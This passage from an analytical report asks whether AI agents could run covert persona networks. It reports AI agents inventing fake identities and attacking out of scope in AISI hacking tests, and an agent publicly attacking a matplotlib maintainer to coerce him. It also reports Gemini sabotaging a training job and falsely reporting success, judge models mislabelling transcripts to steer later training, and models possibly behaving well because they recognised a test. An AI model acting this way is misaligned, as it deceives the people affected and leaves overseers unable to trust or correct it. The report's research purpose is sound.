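| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
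| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column suggests that the low scores are partly due to practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it reasoned mostly about obstacles, so it might have behaved worse if the attack had been easier. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's test for human users. For these models, a lack of ordinary online accounts prevented some of the behavior that alignment training should prevent.

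AISI had first reported on GPT-6 Astra in September, after testing it before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists creating fake identities among the model's actions and reports that it conducted unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. So an OpenAI model has also invented identities unasked, at least in simulation.

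It is less clear whether they have done so in the real world. By September, OpenAI had published notices on incidents involving Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models), RubyGems (a library of software packages) and a service called DSEwiki, as well as nine reports of misaligned behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues cite these, along with incidents at Meta and Google, as evidence that several developers' models attack real targets. But an agent can attack a website without pretending to be anyone, and they cite none of these cases as an example of false identities, so it remains unclear whether any of OpenAI's agents used one.

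The incidents also had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping them together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet, and AISI had deliberately allowed access. The total number of incidents across companies is weak evidence of how often agents invent people.

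### Better training, or better recognition of tests?

In the table, Anthropic's newer models almost never completed the attack, which seems to be good news. Anthropic and AISI agree on the improvement but not on the cause. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

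A simulated test can overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in the real world. The test can also understate the danger if the model behaves unusually well because it thinks someone is checking its alignment.

The first problem is that GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were, so its 32% attack rate might be lower on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues respond that the attacks were outside its instructions even within the simulation. They also point out that Mythos 5 had claimed to be in a simulation while dealing with a real person, so a model's belief that nothing is real does not protect other people.

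Anthropic's newer Claude models may have held back from attacking because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Those suspicions generally went along with not attacking. The newer models wrote that they held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope, but this doesn't settle the question, since a model that wanted to pass the test would have good reason to write the same thing.

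Anthropic's own simulations also showed an improvement, but a much less complete one. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, against roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's simulations, the figure fell from 60% to 0.3%. The two organisations used different scenarios and counted different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but a model that looks almost safe in one set of tests can still look dangerous in another. Even Opus 5.5's perfect score over 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, assuming the runs are independent.

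Training probably helped to some extent, since Anthropic knew about the problem and had strong reasons to work on it, but it is harder to say how much. Researchers could compare runs in which a newer model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. But Anthropic found that even Mythos 5 didn't always say when it was aware of being evaluated, so a model may suspect a test in runs where it voices no suspicion. For now, the low rates are better evidence of how these models behave in tests than of how they would behave during a long, dull assignment that nobody appeared to be watching.

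### Pressure and deceit without false identities

In early 2026, a few months before the AISI incident, an autonomous agent tried to coerce a software maintainer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework that gives AI models broad permissions and tools for personal use. It had proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, treats this as a real-world warning sign.

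Like Mythos 5, the matplotlib agent faced a volunteer who could refuse its code, and it tried to pressure him into changing his mind. But Lynch and colleagues describe one agent publicly attacking one man, and they mention no invented supporters. The case shows that agents sometimes respond to a refusal by attacking the person who refused. It happened outside a hacking test, so the permissive conditions at AISI can't be the only cause of such behaviour.

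Lynch and colleagues mainly studied simulated workplaces, where they searched for serious misconduct. They describe four kinds: secretly sabotaging research, helping a user hide fraud, falsifying judgements about other models, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. The four don't include creating false identities, but this is weak evidence that models wouldn't create them, because the researchers built their scenarios around other failures.

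In the sabotage scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a project after its colleagues overruled its ethical objections. It interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it made a training job do nothing, reported that the job had succeeded, and confessed only when the project lead asked pointed questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though many did so openly. The fraud scenario was closer to a test of obedience. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records for a dishonest founder in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

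The falsified judgements come closest to an AI system trying to shape the future on its own initiative. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to train later models not to make such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts hadn't changed, so the models must have been responding to the stated consequences of the labels.

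Most of this behaviour disappeared when the researchers defined the labels more strictly, which cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%. They had also picked subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views, such as mass surveillance and the welfare of AI systems. Even so, nobody had assigned the judges the aim of protecting those views in future models, and that aim went well beyond their task. The agent in the AISI incident had false identities but was pursuing someone else's goal, while these judges had something like a goal of their own but could pursue it only by giving wrong answers. A self-directed persona campaign would need both false identities and a goal of the system's own, and no published case combines them.

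### Is task-driven deception a precursor to power-seeking?

AISI regards the July incident as a sign of where AI is heading, and wrote that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". One can accept both judgements and still doubt that we can learn much from the incident about AI systems seeking power.

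The main reason to doubt that the agent was seeking power is that its goal was so limited. It was trying to get a piece of data from a simulated network because AISI had asked for it. Most of the signs that would have made the marketing agent's forty fans worrying are missing here. The agent did leave accounts behind, but they were for other agents with the same assignment. It hid its activity from GitHub and the maintainer but left AISI a written record of its reasoning. A system that was patiently gathering power would have had good reason to avoid such a conspicuous and traceable scheme, especially for data that was worthless outside the test.

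The setting is another reason not to generalize from these results. AISI had asked the models to hack, and human hackers routinely lie to the people who guard the systems they target. A model trained on descriptions of such attacks may create a fake account in a hacking challenge but never do so while managing a company's calendar. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity challenges, so they offer no evidence about other work.

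An agent with no hidden ambition could still be a concern if its assignment were longer and broader. Suppose a company gives an agent a year to get planning permission for a data centre. The local officials who can refuse permission would be in the same position as the maintainer. An agent with Mythos 5's habits might invent residents who are enthusiastic about the project, and over the year it could give them histories and have them vouch for one another. The officials would be just as deceived even though the agent was improvising.

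The follow-up work makes that extension more plausible. Knowing that an attack would hurt someone didn't reliably restrain the models, and several stopped mainly because of practical barriers, which more capable models will find easier to overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and again from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They also suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may favour models that convince themselves of whatever conclusion lets them finish. Their evidence is indirect, since they had little information about how the companies train their models. If they are right, training models on longer tasks could strengthen this tendency unless developers correct for it.

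People who call the July incident a precursor could mean that this sort of deception will grow as models are given larger assignments, and the evidence for that is fairly good. They could also mean that a model that deceives to complete its tasks will come to deceive for lasting goals of its own. There is almost no direct evidence for this second claim, either in the incident or in the studies that followed it. It might happen if long training taught a model to value access and influence wherever it found them, but a model could equally keep inventing false identities for each task and abandoning them when the task ends.

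Researchers could test this by letting an agent build false identities for one task, giving it an unrelated second task, and watching whether it maintained or protected the identities once they were no longer useful. The replications of the July incident offer only weak evidence. When models in those replications stopped attacking, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place and didn't withdraw them or build on them. This was careless towards the maintainer, but a system would probably not neglect an asset it meant to keep.

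## Can AI agents run a persona network without human operators?

AI agents can already do most of the daily work of a persona network. In several campaigns in 2025 and 2026, people chose the aim and left much of the rest to software, including which strangers to answer. Nobody has yet documented agents keeping a network going for months after its human operators stopped being involved, as a self-directed campaign would require. The real campaigns below were all delegated or assisted, so they are evidence of what AI can do but not of what it would do unasked.

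### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

The closest thing to a fully automated campaign became public on 18 September 2026. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents created networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the posts.

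People set the aims of these campaigns. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the Times story, says that investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts, which had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as ordinary Americans in large cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and anti-Republican views. One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, ran accounts that supported and opposed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before a national election.

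In most cases the operators had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. They could do this because they used open models, which anyone can download and modify. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that such models can run on private hardware, where no company can shut them down. Human operators have more work to do when the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul company that used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. Claude refused several requests, and the operator had to negotiate the wording before the work could continue.

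The agent-run campaigns were crude, according to the people who described them to the Times. The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from IntelEye itself. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, says in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) that the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and had little success. He describes the project as defensive research and denies that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. A US official, however, told the Times that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. If Sellek is right, people obtained the accounts for the agents, which a misaligned system would have to do without human help.

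Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, and nobody has published the agents' logs, so outsiders can't tell how often a person stepped in. Meta provided some independent support in August, when it reported AI "embedded within automated systems" that produce and distribute content with little human involvement. It also identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but gave no details. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. Their finding may be consistent with the Times report, which doesn't describe the agents adapting to feedback or revising their own tactics.

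"Every stage" can therefore include work of very uneven quality. A network needs to do at least five things well: keep its characters consistent, coordinate them without creating obvious patterns, choose whom to approach, learn from how people respond, and recover when a platform removes accounts.

### Keeping many characters consistent

The best-documented example, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), is an influence-for-hire service that used Claude to manage more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. The operator gave each persona a political alignment and served clients in several countries. Claude kept the characters consistent across platforms, wrote their replies in the appropriate languages, and wrote prompts for image generators. It also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The personas interacted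 with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator was aiming for long-term engagement with moderate political views.

This service gave the model less of the work than the 2026 campaigns did, but may have used it more carefully. A person designed the personas and built the system around Claude, which made the small decisions that a team of employees would once have made. Anthropic called the arrangement semi-autonomous.

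An agent can keep a character consistent by reading its whole history before writing each post, whereas a person running a hundred characters would soon confuse them. But a persona also has to be consistent with what other people know. A fake retired grid engineer can repeat his own biography perfectly and still be unable to name anyone he worked with. Likes and short comments rarely prompt such questions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the characters were inconsistent or how long each one lasted.

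*Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-accredited strategic communications research centre StratCom COE, describes the fake accounts of 2016 to 2020 as static, with thin backstories, and rates the writing of AI-enabled accounts as indistinguishable from a person's. That rating seems right for a single post, but it is much less well supported for a persona who corresponds with the same sceptical official for a year. None of the campaigns described here tested that.

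### Coordinating without visible patterns

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated how agents coordinate a campaign. The researchers, led by the University of Southern California (USC), built an imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten of the agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

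The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the ten influence agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met privately every five rounds to review how their posts had performed and propose tactics. A separate agent then listed the five most popular proposals.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy meetings | Ordinary users |
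|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of influence agents' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | n/a |
| Similarity of posts (1 is the maximum) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per influence post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | n/a |

Knowing who their teammates were gave the agents most of the benefit they got from holding meetings. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate without central planning, and write that theirs received no explicit guidelines for coordinating. However, their appendix describes the prompt in the second condition as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the agents may have had more help than the headline result implies.

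The goal-only condition is better evidence of spontaneous coordination. The agents in it didn't know who their teammates were, yet 82% of their re-shares went to one another. If they had picked accounts at random, the figure would have been about 18%, since each had nine teammates among 49 other accounts. Presumably they found one another because they all posted the same hashtag.

In the meetings, the agents proposed tactics that human propagandists also use: boosting posts that were already doing well, keeping to a unified message, replying to receptive outsiders, promoting one another, and repeating shared phrases. One agent suggested pairing a teammate who posted often with one who had a more engaging style. The agents may have been recalling marketing advice from their training data more than inventing tactics, but that makes little difference for running a campaign.

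Nobody had asked the agents to hide, and the tactics they favoured made them easy to spot. Their posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users, and holding meetings made the posts slightly more alike. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own account of the work, reports that the researchers think platforms could catch such a network by looking at how accounts behave together. The simulation therefore shows that agents can coordinate, but not that they can do so covertly.

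A real network with human managers had the same weakness. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes about 70 fabricated news sites, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The operators had adjusted the tone for different regions, but the articles were still similar enough to expose the network.

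The USC results also depend on simulated users. The "ordinary people" were copies of the same language model as the propagandists, so their willingness to pass on a hashtag is weak evidence about how people would respond. The simulation had accounts and a system that recommended posts, but no investigators trying to break up the network. A random number generator partly determined which actions the agents took, so the study provides little evidence about their sense of timing. The researchers tried only one model and one hashtag. Ballon reports that they later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and got consistent results, which addresses the concern that 50 agents were too few but not the other limitations.

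### Choosing whom to approach

Agents are good at sorting large populations into groups. The Malaysian platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile and target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies with messages about race, religion and royalty. Claude helped build the system, but people decided its purpose, and Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread to real communities.

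Governments have used the same ability to pick out individuals. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. In China, a single religious affairs intelligence office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, replacing many teams of analysts. Governments also used Claude to select surveillance targets. These users had access to state records, but an AI system acting alone would probably have to rely on public information or steal what isn't public.

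A system seeking leverage has to judge particular people accurately. In the electricity example, it had to find a lawyer who was competent, free to take the work, and willing to represent a group she knew only by email. It might be able to check her competence and availability in court records and professional directories, but her willingness depends on her character. Finding thousands of voters who care about religion is easier because a campaign can be wrong about many of them and still work.

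AISI's July incident is the clearest case of an agent choosing its target entirely by itself, but the agent chose poorly. The maintainer it pursued had nothing to do with the test, so even a successful deception might not have brought it closer to the data it was seeking.

### Adapting to feedback

In the USC simulation, agents often explained their choices by citing what had worked. One wrote that it was repeating a message because an earlier version had "already gained some engagement". The network could learn in this simple way because an agent could copy a teammate's success without being told to.

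The learning had limits even in this easy setting. Ordinary users re-shared the influence agents' posts more when the agents were better coordinated, but the comment rate stayed at about one for every three posts, and the audience didn't become more varied. Orlando and colleagues measured these outcomes over only 50 rounds, so their results don't show whether the agents would eventually have noticed that they were reaching the same people and tried something else.

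Some automated campaigns barely adapt. One man in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation with a program that prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. A second program scheduled YouTube videos about a month ahead. Anthropic found that the system needed little supervision once he had set it up, and it produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. It could run unattended because it followed a fixed procedure. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it adjusted when viewers lost interest.

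A misaligned system trying to influence a regulator would have a harder feedback problem than either. Likes arrive within minutes, but a regulator may take months to decide and never explain why. An agent that learned from likes could become steadily more popular while the regulator ignored it. The Mythos 5 agent did respond to a more meaningful signal than likes, a developer's public warning about its code. It could therefore adjust to one person's suspicion within a conversation, though its attempt failed.

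### Recovering after accounts are removed

Rebuilding a network after losing accounts is the skill with the least evidence. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts himself. IntelEye's agents kept working when only a tenth of their accounts functioned, but Sellek doesn't say that they replaced the others. Agents in the AISI incident reused abandoned accounts, but none of them rebuilt a network after losing it.

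Automated recovery from detection exists in hacking. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had flagged its malware, then rebuilt it until they no longer did. The agents could test each new version against those products and get a clear result. The controller of a persona network gets less clear feedback. When a platform deletes an account, the controller may not know which mistake exposed it or which other personas are under suspicion, and an official who has become wary may simply stop replying.

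A replacement account also starts without the old one's reputation. This hardly matters for a campaign that depends on volume, because its anonymous commenters are interchangeable. But the retired engineer would lose the years of helpful answers that made people believe him, and his friends might wonder why he had come back under a different name.

Agents that use a commercial model can also lose access to it if the provider bans their account. In the cases that Anthropic published, it banned the accounts operators used to reach Claude, which cut the personas off from the model that made their decisions and wrote their posts. Operators of open models don't face this risk, and neither would a model that had copied itself to hardware outside the provider's control.

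### What researchers expect next

In a January 2026 *Science* article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues identify five advances that could make AI swarms more capable than older networks of fake accounts. Some components already exist, but the article is largely a forecast, and its claims about harm to democracy are explicitly conditional.

| Expected advance | The forecast | What has happened so far |
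|---|---|---|
| Flexible coordination | One operator runs thousands of personas, which adapt locally and synchronise now and then | Hundreds of agents in crude campaigns, and 10 coordinating agents in the USC simulation |
| Mapping of communities | Agents find vulnerable groups and win followers with tailored appeals | Voter profiling in Malaysia, under human direction |
| Human-like behaviour | Accounts vary enough to defeat older detection systems | Fluent individual posts, but investigators still found the networks |
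| Self-improvement | Swarms run millions of small experiments and spread the winning versions | Simulated agents copied teammates' successful posts |
| Constant presence | Personas live in a community for long periods and gradually change its culture | More than 100 managed personas pursued sustained engagement, with no evidence of cultural change |

The gap is widest in the last two rows, which matter most for a slow campaign to gain power. Millions of experiments would also help much more with finding a catchy slogan than with winning over a particular ministry adviser, because every attempt to win her over has to be made on the same person, who will remember the ones that failed.

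Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also raise the possibility that large groups of agents might develop norms of their own and abandon constraints that their designers had built in. This could turn a delegated campaign into something its operator didn't intend. A misaligned system running a network would face the same problem, since its semi-independent agents might drift away from its goals. The system could avoid this by controlling every persona closely, but the personas would then be more likely to resemble one another.

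Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, because people still supply local knowledge, credibility, access to platforms and strategic judgement. Small open models running on ordinary computers can cut the time and cost of writing short posts in character, but researchers haven't tested them in a coordinated campaign in the real world, and writing is one of the smaller obstacles. A self-directed system would still have to replace what people contribute, and it could struggle in many African languages, for which models have much less training data than for English.

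### How long can agents work reliably?

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of the length of tasks an AI system can handle. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

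Twenty-seven hours covers a lot of persona work. A person who spent half an hour a day on one character would take 54 days to reach it. But a 50% success rate is poor for an operation that has to stay hidden. If an agent's chance of a serious failure were constant over time, a 27-hour horizon would mean about a 36% chance of getting through a 40-hour week without one, and less than a 2% chance of getting through a 160-hour month. At 99% reliability, the agent's horizon would be only about 23 minutes.

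Those figures understate what agents can do in one respect, because most of the work divides into short tasks. Writing a reply takes a few minutes, and one dull reply does no lasting damage. Agents need a long horizon to plan across these tasks, for example to befriend an engineer in March because a public consultation will open in September. METR's trend suggests that such planning will quickly get easier. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate, it would pass 160 hours in a little over nine months.

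Performance on software tasks is an imperfect guide to how well an agent would carry out such a plan. When code fails a test, an agent can restore the previous version and try again, hundreds of times in an hour. But it can't take back an email that has made a lawyer suspicious, and the lawyer may also be checking the agent's story with people it has never heard of. METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but in most of these tasks nobody is trying to find out who the model is.

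Maintaining a false identity is more forgiving than programming in other ways. A single wrong character can break a program, but people often overlook odd remarks and unanswered messages from acquaintances. So a 27-hour time horizon on software tasks could correspond to a much longer or much shorter one for maintaining a false identity. Nobody has published a measurement of this, and the 2026 campaigns can't provide one because their investigators haven't reported how long individual personas lasted before they failed or how often a person had to step in to fix problems.

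## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

In experiments with paid participants, a text conversation of about ten minutes with an AI model typically moves opinions on a policy issue by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and support for a presidential candidate by much less. Skilled human persuaders don't do as well. Most of the change fades within months. AI models can also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums, although the conversations that change the most minds aren't the ones that prompt the most action. Researchers know much less about how well a persona network can influence people by faking agreement.

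### What one conversation can do

In an early study, published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also talk people into such theories.

Voters choosing between two famous candidates are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. This effect is small, but larger than that of the average political advertisement. The participants knew that the AI would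 try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), a warning that a hidden persona's targets would not have.

A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of 10 points or more, probably because fewer people had firm views on the question. Many rules an AI system might want to change, such as a limit on automated electricity trading, are at least as obscure.

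The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 policy issues with 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions tested. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more effective than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and people who had talked to GPT-4o kept between 36% and 42% of the change a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but the British study is the better guide because it was larger.

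An overlapping team then compared AI models with people who had proven skill at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people, without telling them whether their partner was human. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points.

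In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after they had discussed the policy issues. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

The models won largely by writing more. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did about as well as the coached debaters. An AI posing as a person in a live chat would face the same limit, because a supposed retired engineer who produces 300 polished words in under a second won't pass as human for long. The disguise would therefore remove much of the system's advantage over a skilled person. The system would keep more of that advantage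 by email, where long messages are normal and nobody sees how quickly the sender wrote them.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the listener. The gains below are in points on the 100-point opinion scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
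| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when later training was the same |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 | No separate figure |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | No separate figure |

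The persuasion training that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a much larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

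A system without access to a leading model could therefore still argue well if it had records of which replies had changed people's minds. Such records are hard to get. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share the full set of transcripts from the contest with human experts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

Giving models personal details, such as someone's age, party and stated reasons for their view, increased persuasion by at most one point. An earlier debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues had suggested a larger effect. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that people in that experiment changed their minds more after debating a model that had personal information about them than after debating a human, and that this advantage shrank without the information. The British experiments were much larger, so it is safer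 to conclude that the average benefit is small. But neither study tested the effect of what a persona would learn from a year of correspondence with one official, such as whose advice she trusts and which of her past decisions she regrets.

Most of the differences in persuasiveness between models seem to be explained by how many checkable factual claims they make. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the contest with human experts, the models made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed them down.

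Models that made more claims also made more false ones. The researchers estimated that a model combining every advantage would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. Participants rarely noticed the false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied.

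A persona that has to keep an expert's trust can't count on such inattention. The people in these experiments had no professional reason to check what they heard, but a regulator's staff might look up every figure in a submission. A careful system could keep to accurate claims without losing much persuasive power, if it could find enough of them to support its case.

Google DeepMind tested manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as turning someone against a policy or steering them towards a risky investment. They told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone in another. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

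In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they hadn't. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but the version told to use these tactics did no better than the other, though it did have an advantage on some measures in finance and health. The 8.8% is a small sign that the model is inclined to manipulate, since nobody had requested those tactics, although the researchers had supplied the goal.

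### From belief to action

Changing people's opinions helps a power-seeking system only if someone acts on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model asked them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates.

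| Experiment | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions, first study | Signing a real petition | 12.8 points more likely than after a neutral chat |
| Same, second study | Signing a real petition | 19.7 points more likely |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with canvassers | Giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children | AI raised the average gift by 21p and canvassers by 7p |
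| Akbulut and colleagues, public policy | Signing a petition; donating a bonus | More signatures than after reading cards; no detectable change in donations |
| Same, finance | Asking to see an adviser; investing a bonus | No detectable change in requests; more investment |
| Same, health | Asking to see an adviser; paying for a trial of a supplement | No detectable change in either |

The canvassers in the second experiment came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. But when the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI. The uneven results from Google DeepMind suggest that success with one kind of action poorly predicts success with another.

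Changing opinions and prompting action also seem to work differently. In the petition experiments, the models and methods that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, mixed techniques such as helping people plan when and how they would act and asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

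Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that a persona network could find it easier to mobilise people who already agree than to convert others. The invented consumers' group in the electricity example could look for householders who already distrusted the regulator and persuade them to write in before the consultation closed. Their letters would stay on file after their enthusiasm faded, so the quick decay of persuasion would matter less.

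All of these actions required little of participants, however. Lin and colleagues measured how people said they would vote, and none of the other experiments recorded votes in an election. None of the experiments tested whether an official would change a decision that her colleagues would scrutinise, which is what the trading system needed.

### What a false majority adds

Agreement is good evidence when the people who agree have judged independently. Ten engineers who separately conclude that a rule is unsafe are more convincing than one engineer who says so ten times. A persona network makes repetition by one source look like independent agreement, and Schroeder and colleagues call the result a "synthetic consensus". They warn that agents could plant the same view in separate communities and like one another's posts until it seems to have majority support. A few small experiments have tested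 parts of this mechanism.

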